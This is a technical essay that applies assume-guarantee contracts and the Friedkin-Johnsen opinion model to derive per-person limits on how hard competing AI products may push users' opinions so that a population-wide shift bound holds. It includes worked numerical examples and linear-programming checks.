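# Assume-guarantee contracts for deriving local influence limits from a population-wide opinion bound

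## The problem: one bound on a population, many separate systems

Assume-guarantee contracts come from formal verification, the branch of computer science that uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a stated requirement. Engineers use contracts to split one requirement on a large system into smaller requirements on its parts. Each team then checks its own part, and nobody has to analyse the whole system at once. The technique originated in software and control systems, but it might also apply to a limit on how far several AI systems may jointly move public opinion.

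Suppose a chatbot, a news recommender and a search assistant, each from a different company, reach the same million people. A regulator rules that together the products may not move the average opinion on a carbon tax by more than 0.03, on a scale where 0 is complete opposition and 1 is complete support.

No company can check this rule by looking only at its own product. Suppose each of the three finds that its product raises the average by 0.02. Each is under the limit, but if the effects add, the total is 0.06, twice what the rule allows. If one product instead lowered the average by 0.02, the total would be 0.02 and the rule would hold, even though the other two products had not changed. Each company's effect is also hard to measure because people talk to each other. Someone persuaded by a chatbot can persuade a colleague who has never used it, and no company's logs would record the colleague's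 change of mind.

A company could check a limit on its own product. So the question is whether anyone can work backwards from the rule to separate limits for each product that guarantee the rule holds if every company keeps to its own.

### What the population bound limits

For a population of n people, write x_i(t) for the opinion of person i at step t, and x⁰_i(t) for the opinion the same person would have held at that step without the AI systems' influence. That second course of opinions is the baseline. The difference e_i(t) = x_i(t) − x⁰_i(t) is person i's shift, and the population bound is the requirement that

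|e_1(t) + … + e_n(t)| / n ≤ ε for every t,

with ε = 0.03 in the example. The words "for every t" matter. A campaign that lifts the average by 0.10 in the week before a vote and then lets it sink back is a breach, even if a survey a month later finds nothing.

The population bound limits how far the three products shift the average opinion, which is different from requiring the average to stay inside a fixed interval, say between 0.47 and 0.53. A fuel crisis might move the average from 0.50 to 0.60 without any influence from AI systems, which would violate the interval requirement but not the population bound. If the crisis would have moved the average to 0.60, but a steady supply of reassuring material from the three products held it at 0.50, the average would stay inside the interval. The products would still have shifted it by −0.10, more than three times what the bound permits. The bound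 also doesn't limit polarization, the spread of opinions around the average. For example, products that raise half the population by 0.2 and lower the other half by 0.2 leave the average unchanged.

A pollster can measure the population's actual average opinion but not the baseline, which is what the average would be if the same million people lived without the products. In a mathematical model, one can compute the average's course with and without the products and subtract. In practice, the shift can only be estimated, so two honest analysts may disagree about whether the rule held.

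### Contracts

In *Specifying and Analyzing Networked and Layered Control Systems Operating on Multiple Clocks*, Incer, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues (2024) compare a contract to the datasheet of an electronic component, which lists what the part needs from its surroundings and what it delivers in return. They trace the idea to the pre- and postconditions of Floyd-Hoare logic, a method for proving programs correct. Meyer later suggested the word "contract" for use in the programming language Eiffel, and Benveniste and colleagues extended the theory from software to systems of any kind.

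The formal version uses only sets. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka, 2026) uses M for the set of all behaviors that could occur, where a behavior is a complete record of what every part of the system does over the period of interest. A contract is a pair (A, G) of subsets of M.

The assumption A contains the behaviors in which a part's surroundings do what the part needs. For a baker, A contains the behaviors in which flour arrives by five in the morning.

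The guarantee G contains the behaviors in which the part produces the required result, which here is bread in the shop by seven. The baker meets the contract if every behavior open to him that lies in A also lies in G, so the contract requires nothing of him on a day without flour.

Saturation includes that last point in the guarantee by replacing G with G ∪ (M \ A), which adds every behavior in which the assumption fails. The baker's saturated guarantee is "bread by seven, or no flour by five". The same bakers meet the contract as before, and the two remaining definitions become shorter, so all contracts from here on are saturated.

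A contract (A₂, G₂) refines a weaker contract (A₁, G₁), and can replace it, if A₂ ⊇ A₁ and G₂ ⊆ G₁. This means the refining contract requires no more of its surroundings and guarantees no less. For example, a baker who can wait until six for flour and still have bread out by half past six can take over the first baker's order.

Composition gives the contract that a system meets when each part meets its own. For contracts (A_l, G_l), the guarantee of the composition is the intersection of all the G_l, and its assumption is

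(⋂ A_l) ∪ (M \ ⋂ G_l).

A miller now joins the story, and he delivers flour by five if grain reaches him by midnight. Together, the miller and baker deliver bread by seven if grain arrives by midnight. The second half of the formula removes flour from the assumption. If the grain arrives and both men keep their contracts, the flour is there by five, so nobody outside the pair has to supply it. Grain can arrive without flour following only if the miller breaks his contract. The composed guarantee already excludes all such behaviors, so the formula adds them to the assumption.

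A correct decomposition of a global contract is a set of local contracts whose composition refines it. If the shopkeeper's global contract is "bread by seven, provided grain arrives by midnight", the miller's and the baker's contracts are a correct decomposition of it. Incer and colleagues state that if the composition of two contracts refines a third, then any two parts that meet the first two contracts form, when connected, a system that meets the third. A designer can therefore analyze the contracts once and then check each part only against its own contract. They demonstrated this with contracts for two programs that balance a pendulum. One program plans the path and the other follows it, each on its own processor and clock. The pendulum behaved as intended while the programs met the requirements from the contract analysis, and failed when they did not.

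Kanno and colleagues prove that the refinement is also necessary for the networks they study. If it fails, the network can miss its global requirement even when every group of agents meets its contract.

For the carbon-tax rule, the global contract has the whole of M as its assumption, so it holds without conditions. Its guarantee is the set of behaviors that satisfy the population bound. Each component has a local contract, and a component could be one AI system or one user together with all the AI systems that reach that user. In the networks of Kanno and colleagues, the global requirement is a list of separate requirements, each about a single agent. The population bound instead limits an average, so whether a shift of 0.05 in one person is acceptable depends on everybody else's shifts. Someone therefore has to replace the bound on the average with separate limits that are sufficient for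 it before contracts can be used.

### How opinions move from step to step

A contract about one person's opinion has to contain assumptions about the people that person listens to, and for that it needs a model of how opinions spread. The oldest candidate is repeated averaging. Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, follow it from the social psychologist French to DeGroot, who wanted a procedure for pooling the judgements of experts. In the DeGroot model each person replaces their opinion at every step by a weighted average of everyone's current opinions:

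x_i(t+1) = Σ_j W_ij x_j(t).

W_ij is the weight that person i gives to person j, and it may be zero. The weights each person gives, including the weight W_ii on their own current opinion, sum to 1. The influence matrix W contains all these weights.

If everyone gives some weight to themselves, and at least one person can reach all the others through chains of influence, this process always ends in consensus. Real groups often go on disagreeing. Friedkin and Johnsen therefore gave each person an anchor, an innate opinion that never changes and that modellers usually set equal to the starting opinion x_i(0):

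x_i(t+1) = λ_i x_i(0) + (1 − λ_i) Σ_j W_ij x_j(t).

The number λ_i, between 0 and 1, is person i's stubbornness. A person with λ_i = 1 never changes their opinion, and if λ_i = 0 for everyone, the model reduces to the DeGroot model. (Proskurnikov and Tempo use λ for the reverse, susceptibility to others, and their remark that Λ = 0 gives the DeGroot model is a slip for Λ = I.) The model is attractive for its simplicity and its record in experiments. *Countering Election Sway* (2025) cites Friedkin and Bullo for the claim that no other model of opinion change has been tested in a consistent series of experiments on people.

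An example with two people shows how this works. Ann starts at 0.2 with stubbornness 0.5, and splits the remaining weight equally between her own current opinion and Ben's. Ben starts at 0.8 with stubbornness 0.2, and splits his remaining weight 0.25 to Ann and 0.75 to himself. At the first step, Ann's weighted average is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, so her new opinion is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35. Ben's weighted average is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.65, so his new opinion is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.68. The second step averages 0.35 and 0.68 instead of the starting opinions but keeps the anchors at 0.2 and 0.8, which moves Ann to 0.3575 and Ben to 0.638. In the long run they settle at 0.32 and 0.56, whereas the DeGroot model with the same weights would bring both to 0.6.

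That is the baseline. Now let a chatbot reach Ann and never Ben. The simplest way to put it in the model is to add a push u_i(t) to the right-hand side of the update, the change that AI components make to person i's opinion in one step. There are other ways. *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* (2024) adds the recommender to the network as an artificial user, whose opinion is the position of the item it recommends. A plain push has the advantage of leaving open how the product produces its effect. With a push of 0.05 on Ann at every step:

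| Step | Ann, baseline | Ben, baseline | Ann, with push | Ben, with push | Average shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.350 | 0.680 | 0.400 | 0.680 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.3575 | 0.638 | 0.420 | 0.648 | 0.036 |

By the second step Ben has moved by 0.010, although the chatbot has never reached him. Averaged over the two people, the push is 0.025 per step, which is less than 0.03. The population bound still fails at step two, because part of each earlier push remains in their opinions when the next one arrives. If the chatbot keeps going, Ann's shift settles at 0.08 and Ben's at 0.04. The average is then 0.06, the same overshoot as in the carbon-tax case, but with a single product. How small the push would have to be to satisfy the bound depends on how stubborn Ann and Ben are and how much they listen to each other, and the chatbot's maker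 observes neither directly.

### Earlier formal verification of opinion models

Few studies have applied formal methods to opinion models. Gyftopoulos, Efraimidis and Katsaros (2019) come closest to the population bound in *Formal Analysis of DeGroot Influence Problems using Probabilistic Model Checking*. The DeGroot model has the same mathematics as a Markov chain, a random walk whose next step depends only on its current position, so they could analyze it with PRISM, a program that automatically checks properties of such chains. Their main test case was Zachary's record of the ties among 34 members of a karate club that split after a quarrel over the price of lessons. They gave opinion 1 to the 17 members who followed the instructor and 0 to the 17 who followed the club's officer, and assumed that every member gives half the weight to their own opinion.

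Without interference, the model club reaches consensus at 0.519. The officer can interfere by strengthening one link for each of his supporters, either to another member or to the supporter's own opinion. The best strategy PRISM found for him lowers the consensus to 0.455. When the instructor can also do this with his own supporters, the consensus is 0.552. These shifts from the 0.519 baseline, −0.064 and +0.033, would both breach a bound of 0.03. In the second case, the consensus ends above the baseline even though the officer is still pulling it down, so the sign of the total shift does not show what any one influencer was doing.

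The same experiments give a reason not to check a whole population of a million people and three companies at once. On generated networks of 100 people, PRISM took an average of 0.2 seconds for the plain DeGroot model, about 21 seconds with one influencer and about 25 minutes with two. An ordinary numerical solver handled the one-influencer case in a hundredth of a second, but with two influencers it could only use brute force, which did not finish in reasonable time except on very small networks.

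*Formal Verification of Opinion Formation in Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2016) verifies the behaviour of robot swarms without checking each swarm size separately. In the protocol it checks, a swarm has to choose between two sites, one twice as good as the other. Each robot adopts the majority opinion among 25 randomly chosen neighbours and spends longer advertising its site the better that site is. Kouvaros and Lomuscio built a single finite model that records only the share of the swarm in each state, and proved that whatever holds in the model holds in every swarm much larger than a robot's neighbourhood. Their tool then took about five seconds to confirm that the swarm settles on the better site. A rule about a million people also needs a guarantee that does not depend on head count. But the proof covers the swarm's average behaviour and leaves out chance deviations, and it relies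 on every robot running the same program, which neither people nor competing AI products do.

More recent work extends formal tools to a wider range of models. Olarte, Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *Unified Opinion Dynamic Modeling as Concurrent Set Relations in Rewriting Logic*, express the standard opinion models in one formal language and report a first exploration of checking them automatically. *Approximate Simulation-Based Verification of Compatibility of the Friedkin-Johnsen Model with Binary Observations* (2026) considers the Friedkin-Johnsen model in the case where observers see only binary data, and replaces it with finite models that approximately reproduce its behavior over time.

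As of October 2026, no published work appears to use contracts to derive limits for separate AI systems from a population-wide opinion bound. Research on recommenders sometimes addresses almost the opposite problem. For example, *On personal recommendations in social networks* (2026) looks for the recommendations that bring a whole community to a chosen target opinion. Anyone who wants the derivation has to assemble it from work published for other purposes, chiefly the contract algebra of control engineering and the Friedkin-Johnsen update.

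## Deriving local limits by contract

With separate limits, a company could test a new version of its chatbot before release, without seeing its competitors' logs or waiting for a poll. The other companies' results would stay valid. Engineers split requirements on power grids and road traffic for the same reason. Separate limits would help competing AI companies even more, since they have good reasons not to show each other their systems.

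The definitions of refinement and composition determine whether a given set of local contracts is sufficient, but they don't specify how far Ben's opinion may shift, given how far Ann's may, or how hard a chatbot may push each of them. Control engineers have the same problem with machines, and they usually treat the missing numbers as unknowns and solve for them.

### Contracts with the numbers left open

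A ferry company might promise to arrive within ten minutes of schedule if the wind stays below 30 km/h, and within half an hour if it stays below 60. The promise has one number in its assumption (the wind speed) and another in its guarantee (the delay). A parameterized contract leaves both numbers open and includes a map from the assumed number to the guaranteed one. Al Khatib and Zamani (2020), in *Controller synthesis for interconnected systems using parametric assume-guarantee contracts*, explain the advantage over a contract with fixed numbers, which has to cover the worst surroundings the part could meet and so gives a loose guarantee even when conditions are mild.

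Kim, Arcak and Seshia (2017) introduced these templates in *A Small Gain Theorem for Parametric Assume-Guarantee Contracts* and connected them to the older small-gain theorem from control theory. By that theorem, when two systems feed into each other, a bounded disturbance has a bounded effect if the product of their amplification factors is below 1. For example, when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker, noise dies away if each trip round the loop makes it quieter, but builds to a howl if each trip makes it louder. They proved a version for parameterized contracts that contains the classical theorem as a special case and also covers requirements other than staying near a fixed point. In their test case, they certified that traffic on two connected stretches of freeway jams intermittently.

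Chen, Anderson and colleagues (2018), in *Compositional Set Invariance in Network Systems with Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, treat networks in which every part has to stay within bounds forever. Write y_i for the bound on the output of part i. If the neighbours' outputs stay within their bounds, part i can guarantee some bound on its own output, and a map g_i gives that bound. Larger bounds on the neighbours never lead to a smaller guarantee. A set of bounds is valid if

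g_i(neighbours' bounds) ≤ y_i for every part i.

Each part can then guarantee at least as much as the other parts assume about it. Chen and colleagues prove that a network that starts within valid bounds never leaves them.

The proof has to deal with a circle, because part 1 relies on part 2 while part 2 relies on part 1. Chen and colleagues break it with time. Each part assumes that its neighbours stay within bounds up to some moment, and guarantees its own bound up to one step later. All parts start within bounds, so the guarantees extend by one step, then by another, without end. (The 2018 text has one condition of the general theorem backwards, so that assumptions imply guarantees. The longer version by Chen, Anderson and colleagues (2019), *Safety-Critical Control Synthesis for Network Systems with Control Barrier Functions*, has it the right way round, with the guarantees of the parts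 implying the assumptions of their neighbours.)

Finding valid bounds is a separate task. In *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta (2020) remark that earlier work had no satisfying way to search for them. Their method, for linear systems, solves a small problem for each part several times instead of one large, intractable problem.

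Chen and colleagues use epigraphs to search for bounds. The epigraph of a function is the region on and above its graph, and part i's condition holds exactly when the point formed by its neighbours' bounds and its own bound lies in the epigraph of g_i. Engineers compute this region for each part separately, and a central program then looks for one list of bounds that meets every part's condition. The program needs the regions but not the parts' inner workings, which would suit companies that keep their systems secret. If an exact region is too hard to compute, a smaller region inside it also works, since any bounds the program finds there are still valid. Applying the maps g_i to valid bounds gives new bounds that are at least as tight, and repeating this step always converges.

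One test of the method used a standard nine-node power grid network, with generators at three nodes and only loads at the other six. A sudden change in supply or demand at one node disturbs the others through the voltage phase, and a large swing in frequency can damage equipment. For each node, the method computed a set of states that the node can stay inside as long as its neighbours' phases keep within given bounds. The search found a valid contract. A supervisor was then added to each node, which lets the existing controller run unless the node is about to leave its set.

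In the simulation, the frequency never deviated by more than the permitted 0.005 radians per second. This is good evidence that the calculation works. But the simulated grid obeyed the same equations that the bounds were derived from, so the test could not reveal an error in those equations.

### The shift equation

The following derivation applies theorems from these publications, none of which is about opinions, to the Friedkin-Johnsen model. It has not been peer reviewed, but its steps are short enough to check by hand.

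Start with the update for person i, with the push u_i(t) added:

x_i(t+1) = λ_i x_i(0) + (1 − λ_i) Σ_j W_ij x_j(t) + u_i(t).

The baseline opinion x⁰_i obeys the same equation without the last term. Subtracting one from the other leaves

e_i(t+1) = (1 − λ_i) Σ_j W_ij e_j(t) + u_i(t).

The innate opinion has cancelled, because it is the same with and without the products. For the whole population at once, the equation is

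e(t+1) = C e(t) + u(t), with C = (I − Λ)W and e(0) = 0.

The entry C_ij is the fraction of person j's shift that reaches person i one step later. Each row of C sums to 1 − λ_i, so a person with stubbornness 0.3 picks up at most 70% of the shift in the people around them. Ann's row is (0.25, 0.25) and Ben's is (0.2, 0.6). A push of 0.05 on Ann shifts her by 0.05 after one step and shifts Ben by 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.010 one step later, as in the earlier table.

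The shift equation uses differences from the baseline, not opinions themselves, so an analyst can bound the shift without knowing what anyone thinks about the carbon tax or what they would have thought without the products. This requires a broad definition of the push. If a recommender changes whose posts Ann sees, the resulting change in her opinion in that step belongs in u_i, along with the effect of anything she reads from a chatbot.

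### The contracts and the proof

Person i's contract assumes that the shift of every person j to whom i listens stays within δ_j, and that the push on i stays within b_i at every step. It guarantees that i's own shift stays within δ_i. These limits apply to sizes, so a push of −0.01 counts the same as one of 0.01.

Person i's shift is largest when everyone they listen to has shifted by the full permitted amount in one direction and the products push as hard as they may in that direction too. It is then Σ_j C_ij δ_j + b_i. Person i meets the contract if this total is no larger than δ_i. Written for everybody at once, the condition is

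Cδ + b ≤ δ.

This is Chen and colleagues' validity condition with g_i(δ) = Σ_j C_ij δ_j + b_i, where the people i listens to include i.

Ben's contract is a claim about how he reacts to other people, and it is true if the model describes him correctly. He has promised nothing, and no regulator could oblige him to keep his shift below 0.04. The obligation falls on the companies. Each company's contract has no assumption and guarantees that its pushes stay within their limits.

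The proof that all the contracts hold together goes by induction over time steps. At step 0 nobody has shifted, so |e_i(0)| = 0 ≤ δ_i for everyone. Now suppose that |e_j(t)| ≤ δ_j holds for every person j at some step t. Then, for each person i,

|e_i(t+1)| ≤ Σ_j C_ij |e_j(t)| + |u_i(t)| ≤ Σ_j C_ij δ_j + b_i ≤ δ_i.

The first inequality holds because the size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes of its terms, and no entry of C is negative. The second uses the bounds at step t and the limits on the pushes, and the third is the condition Cδ + b ≤ δ. So the bounds also hold at step t+1 and, by induction, at every step. Ann's bound at one step depends on Ben's bound only at the previous step, so the argument is not circular. Contracts without such a delay need further conditions.

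The population bound now follows. The size of the average shift is at most the average of the sizes, which is at most the average of the δ_i. If

(δ_1 + … + δ_n) / n ≤ ε,

the average opinion never moves more than ε away from the baseline. In the language of contracts, the composition of the local contracts refines the global one. The companies' guarantees supply what the people's contracts assume about pushes, and the people's guarantees supply what they assume about each other. Nothing remains for an outside party to provide.

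The bound holds however a company chooses its pushes within the limit. A product may push Ann only on Mondays, react to her mood, or coordinate with the other products. The bound also holds when a push would carry someone's opinion above 1, the end of the scale, because cutting the opinion off at 1 only brings it closer to a baseline that lies between 0 and 1.

### From shift bounds to limits on pushes

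The shift bounds δ_i describe people, so a company needs the limits b_i, which apply to its product. Once the δ_i are chosen, the largest push that person i's contract tolerates is b_i = δ_i − Σ_j C_ij δ_j. *Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Monir, Ait Si and colleagues, 2025) builds a general method on a quantity of this kind, called resilience, which is the largest disturbance under which a part still meets its requirement. The method uses resilience to adjust assumptions and guarantees across the network in turn.

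The regulator can also remove the shift bounds from the rule altogether. For given limits b, any valid δ satisfies δ ≥ b + Cδ. Replacing the δ on the right by the same expression, over and over, gives

δ ≥ b + Cb + C²b + C³b + …

The terms mean that people carry this step's push in full, plus what remains of the last step's push after one round of conversation, plus what remains of the push before that after two rounds, and so on. The sum equals (I − C)⁻¹b. It satisfies Cδ + b = δ exactly, so it is a valid choice, and therefore the smallest one.

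Its average over the population is a weighted sum of the limits, and the rule becomes

Σ_i p_i b_i ≤ ε.

The network weight p_i is the sum of column i of (I − C)⁻¹, divided by n. It measures how far the population average finally moves per unit of constant push on person i. The weights also obey

p_i = 1/n + Σ_j p_j C_ji,

where 1/n is person i's own share of the average, and the sum is what i passes on to the people who listen to them.

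The weights are 1.2 for Ann and 2 for Ben. A chatbot that reaches only Ann may push her by at most 0.03 / 1.2 = 0.025 per step, half as much as in the earlier example. If it reached only Ben, the limit would be 0.03 / 2 = 0.015. Ben's limit is lower because he is less stubborn and mostly follows his own current opinion, so a push stays with him longer.

The small-gain formula gives the same weights. Ann's condition is δ_A ≥ 0.25 δ_A + 0.25 δ_B + b_A, which rearranges to δ_A ≥ 1.33 b_A + 0.33 δ_B. Ben's rearranges to δ_B ≥ 2.5 b_B + 0.5 δ_A. The amplification factors round the loop are 0.33 and 0.5, with a product of about 0.17, well below 1. On a chart of δ_A against δ_B, each condition allows everything on one side of a straight line. Chen and colleagues draw the same picture for two connected systems. The two allowed regions overlap in a wedge whose corner is the tightest valid contract.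 With a push limit of 0.05 on Ann and none allowed on Ben, the corner lies at (0.08, 0.04), where their shifts settled in the example.

In the DeGroot model with the same weights, nobody is stubborn and both amplification factors are 1. The two lines are then parallel, so there is no corner, and the regions don't meet unless both limits are zero. A push of 0.001 per step on everybody would raise the average by 0.001 at every step, and the total rise would pass 0.03 at step 31. For the sum b + Cb + C²b + … to be finite, each person must be at least slightly stubborn, or listen directly or through others to somebody who is.

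### Whether the limits are stricter than they need to be

The proof adds up worst cases, but the resulting limits are no stricter than necessary if the pushes all go the same way. Suppose the products push every person upwards by exactly b_i at every step. After t steps the shift is b + Cb + … + C^(t−1)b, which climbs towards (I − C)⁻¹b, so the average shift climbs towards Σ p_i b_i. If that sum were larger than ε, the average shift would eventually exceed ε even though every company had respected its limits. A regulator who sets limits person by person, without knowing which way the products will push, therefore can't set looser limits than Σ p_i b_i ≤ ε allows. Pushes in opposite directions partly cancel, and the limits don't account for this, which is one drawback of splitting the bound.

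The rule is simplest when everyone has the same stubbornness λ and the same limit b. Every row of C then sums to 1 − λ, so if everyone's shift bound is ε, the condition reads (1 − λ)ε + b ≤ ε, or

b = λε.

With λ = 0.3 and ε = 0.03, the products together may push each person by at most 0.009 per step. If they push by the full amount at every step, the average shift is 0.009 after one step, 0.025 after five and 0.029 after ten, and it never reaches 0.03. The per-step limit is less than a third of the limit on the total shift because earlier pushes persist.

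If stubbornness varies, the limits b_i = λ_i ε also work. Each person's shift is again bounded by ε, and the resulting bound on the average shift is still exactly ε because Σ p_i λ_i always equals 1. Each p_i λ_i is the weight of person i's innate opinion in the population's final average opinion, and these weights must sum to 1. For Ann and Ben the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, which give 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44, the average of their final baseline opinions. Their limits λ_i ε are 0.015 for Ann and 0.006 for Ben.

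To set limits this way, a regulator needs to know each person's stubbornness but not the influence matrix. To allow larger pushes on some people and smaller ones on others under the same bound, the regulator also needs the matrix.

### Three people

In a group of three, person 1 listens equally to persons 2 and 3, who listen only to person 1. Everyone has stubbornness 0.5, and the bound ε is 0.06. Person 1 picks up a quarter of each of the others' shifts (half of 0.5), and each of them picks up half of person 1's. The equations for the network weights are

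p_1 = 1/3 + 0.5 p_2 + 0.5 p_3, p_2 = 1/3 + 0.25 p_1, p_3 = 1/3 + 0.25 p_1.

The solution is p_1 = 0.889 and p_2 = p_3 = 0.556, so the limits have to satisfy 0.889 b_1 + 0.556 b_2 + 0.556 b_3 ≤ 0.06. A push on person 1 uses up 1.6 times as much of the bound as the same push on person 2. Many choices of limits use the bound exactly:

| Who may be pushed | b_1 | b_2 | b_3 | δ_1 | δ_2 | δ_3 | Average of δ |
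| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone equally | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| Persons 2 and 3 | 0 | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.036 | 0.072 | 0.072 | 0.060 |
| Person 1 | 0.0675 | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.060 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 0.108 | 0 | 0.036 | 0.126 | 0.018 | 0.060 |

If person 1 gets no push, the other two can get 0.054 each, which raises the total push per step from 0.090 to 0.108. Person 1 still shifts by up to 0.036, entirely through the influence of the other two.

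In the last row of the table, the products push only person 2. That person may move by 0.126, more than twice ε, and the population bound still holds. A regulator who maximized only the total push would rate this allocation equal to the one for persons 2 and 3, since both total 0.108 per step. The bound on the average doesn't determine who should bear the influence. A regulator who cares about that has to add limits on the δ_i. These are also linear inequalities, so the rest of the method stays the same.

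The allocation for persons 2 and 3 also shows how Chen and colleagues' iteration tightens a cautious guess. Suppose an analyst knows the limits but not the shift bounds, and guesses 0.12 for everyone. This guess is valid because, with neighbours at 0.12, person 1 shifts by at most 0.06 and the others by at most 0.06 + 0.054 = 0.114. But its average is 0.12, twice the permitted 0.06, so it does not yet show that the rule holds. Repeatedly applying Cδ + b lowers the average to 0.096, then 0.075, 0.069 and 0.064, approaching 0.060. A first guess of 0.10 would have been invalid, because persons 2 and 3 could then guarantee only 0.104, which is above the guess.

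### Several companies and one person

So far b_i has been a limit on everything that AI products do to person i in one step. If several companies reach the same person, they have to share it. Write b_ik for the limit on company k's push on person i. The joint push is never larger than the sum of the separate pushes, so it is enough that

b_i1 + b_i2 + … ≤ b_i.

In the carbon-tax case, with λ = 0.3 for everyone, the chatbot, the news recommender and the search assistant could each take 0.003 of the 0.009. Each company can then compare its own product's effect on a user with that limit, whatever the other two are doing.

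Equal shares leave some of the allowance unused when a company reaches only part of the population. The regulator can instead give company k a share ε_k of the population bound itself, with the shares adding up to ε, and let the company choose any limits with Σ_i p_i b_ik ≤ ε_k. Because the shift equation is linear, the companies' effects add, and ε_k is also the most that company k could move the average on its own.

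Suppose each of the three companies receives 0.01, and the chatbot reaches only half the people, who have typical network weights. It may push each of its users by 0.006. These users receive up to 0.012 per step from all three products together, and everyone else up to 0.006, but the average is still safe.

This solves the problem in the original carbon-tax example, where each product met the rule alone but the three together broke it. But a company that wants to move its allowance between users needs their network weights, which its own logs don't contain. If a fourth company enters the market, it gets no share unless the existing three give up part of theirs.

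### Checking the contracts by linear programming

In practice, different teams would write the contracts at different times, with round numbers and extra conditions, and somebody would have to check that they still imply the population bound. Sharf, Besselink and Johansson (2024) give an algorithm for this check in *Contract composition for dynamical control systems*, and call the claim that a decomposition is correct a "vertical contract".

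The algorithm requires all assumptions and guarantees to be linear inequalities over a limited period, as the opinion contracts are. For each component, it computes the largest possible violation of that component's assumption while the other components keep their guarantees. One more computation finds the largest possible violation of the global guarantee. Each computation is a linear program, which maximizes a linear expression under linear constraints, and fast software for solving these has existed for decades. Under mild technical conditions, the claim holds exactly when none of these maximum violations is positive. Sharf and colleagues allow components to rely on each other in loops if every loop contains a delay, and the shift equation meets this condition because every link between people has a delay.

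Three people and two companies make five components, so the check takes six programs, one for each component and one for the global guarantee. Suppose the limits are 0, 0.054 and 0.054, and person 1's contract assumes that persons 2 and 3 each shift by no more than 0.06, while their own contracts guarantee only 0.072. The program for person 1 then returns a violation of 0.012, which shows that the contracts don't fit together and where the error is. After the error is corrected, the program returns zero. The program for the global guarantee also returns zero, since the average of 0.036, 0.072 and 0.072 is exactly 0.06. The companies' programs are trivial because their contracts have no assumptions to violate.

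A separate check determines whether each component meets its own contract. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for Dynamical Systems* (Sharf, Besselink and colleagues, 2020) also uses linear programs for this check, combined with induction over time. For person i, the program maximizes Σ_j C_ij e_j + u_i over all shifts e_j and pushes u_i within their bounds. The maximum is Σ_j C_ij δ_j + b_i, so person i meets the contract if row i of Cδ + b ≤ δ holds.

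The 2024 test case is a line of vehicles on a single-lane highway. Every follower has to keep at least two seconds behind the vehicle in front and stay below 100 km/h. Sharf and colleagues split each follower into a physical part and a controller, each with its own contract. For the shortest line, they tried two quite different controllers that both met the controller contract. One drives as fast as the contract allows, and the other plans five steps ahead and aims for 90 km/h. In simulation, the follower met both requirements with either controller, even as the leader braked and accelerated hard between 95 and 10 km/h. Swapping the controllers didn't require analyzing the whole system again. A company that replaces the model behind its chatbot could also avoid repeating the full analysis, as long as the new model's influence stays within the old limits.

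Computing time rises faster than the number of components. The check took about 2 seconds for 2 components, 32 seconds for 98 and 289 seconds for 198. The number of programs grows in proportion to the number of components, but each program also gets larger, so about twice as many components took about nine times as long. Using a general solver this way for a million people would take far too long to be practical.

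The basic opinion contracts don't need a solver, because the answers to their linear programs are already known. The check takes one weighted sum for each person, over the people they listen to, and then one average over the population. This is practical even for a person with 500 contacts, since only the weighted sum of the contacts' bounds matters. Chen and colleagues make the same point about their own search in the 2019 version, where the work grows in proportion to the size of the network if each part has few neighbours or if the neighbours' effects simply add together.

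The local limits need recalculating only when the inputs that describe people change, such as an estimate of someone's stubbornness, and not when a product gets a new version.

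## Measuring and correcting the aggregate instead

The limits on pushes can fail if the estimates behind them are wrong. Suppose a regulator believes that everyone has stubbornness 0.3, and so lets the three companies together push each person by 0.009 per step. If the true figure is 0.2, the average shift approaches 0.009 / 0.2 = 0.045 instead of 0.03. It crosses the bound at step 5, even though every company has kept to its limit and every local check has passed.

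Someone who measured the average shift would notice this, which is the main argument for pursuing a population-wide aim at the level of the population. A thermostat keeps a house at 20 degrees without anyone calculating how much heat escapes through each window, even if somebody leaves one open. Similarly, a central operator could measure opinions, adjust what the AI products recommend, and measure again, without knowing in advance how stubborn anyone is.

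Central correction can also permit more influence under the same bound, because an operator who watches the total can let opposite pushes cancel. The difference is greatest when nobody is stubborn. The contracts then generally allow no steady pushing, whereas an operator could allow some and undo the drift later with pushes in the other direction.

### Online feedback optimization

Chandrasekaran, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024) develop such a loop in detail in *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization*. Online feedback optimization is a control method that steers a system towards its best steady state using measurements instead of a full model. Their recommender is designed to increase clicks while limiting polarization, but the same loop could steer the average opinion towards a target.

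Opinions and recommended items both have positions between −1 and 1. The opinion model is Friedkin-Johnsen with one more influence, the position of the item each person receives. If the recommended positions p stay constant, opinions settle at some x that depends on p. The recommender looks for the p that minimizes

φ(p, x) = −(expected clicks) + γ · (polarization),

where γ sets how much polarization matters. It improves p in small steps:

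p ← Π[p − η(∇_p φ + Hᵀ ∇_x φ)].

Here η is the step size, ∇_p φ is the direct effect of a changed recommendation on clicks, and Hᵀ ∇_x φ is the effect that comes through changed opinions. H is the sensitivity matrix, whose entry H_ij is how far person i's final opinion moves per unit change in the position recommended to person j. Π moves any position outside the scale back to −1 or 1, which is the only hard constraint. The objective only penalizes polarization, so enough extra clicks can outweigh it.

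The operator sees clicks but neither opinions nor H, so the algorithm estimates the rest as it goes:

1. It holds the recommendations fixed for a while (60 steps in the simulations) and records each user's click rate.
2. A neural network turns click rates and recommended positions into estimated opinions.
3. A Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking hidden quantities through noisy data, compares the latest change in estimated opinions with the latest change in recommendations and updates H.
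4. A second neural network predicts clicks. The algorithm varies its inputs slightly to estimate the gradients of φ, then takes one step and sends out new recommendations.

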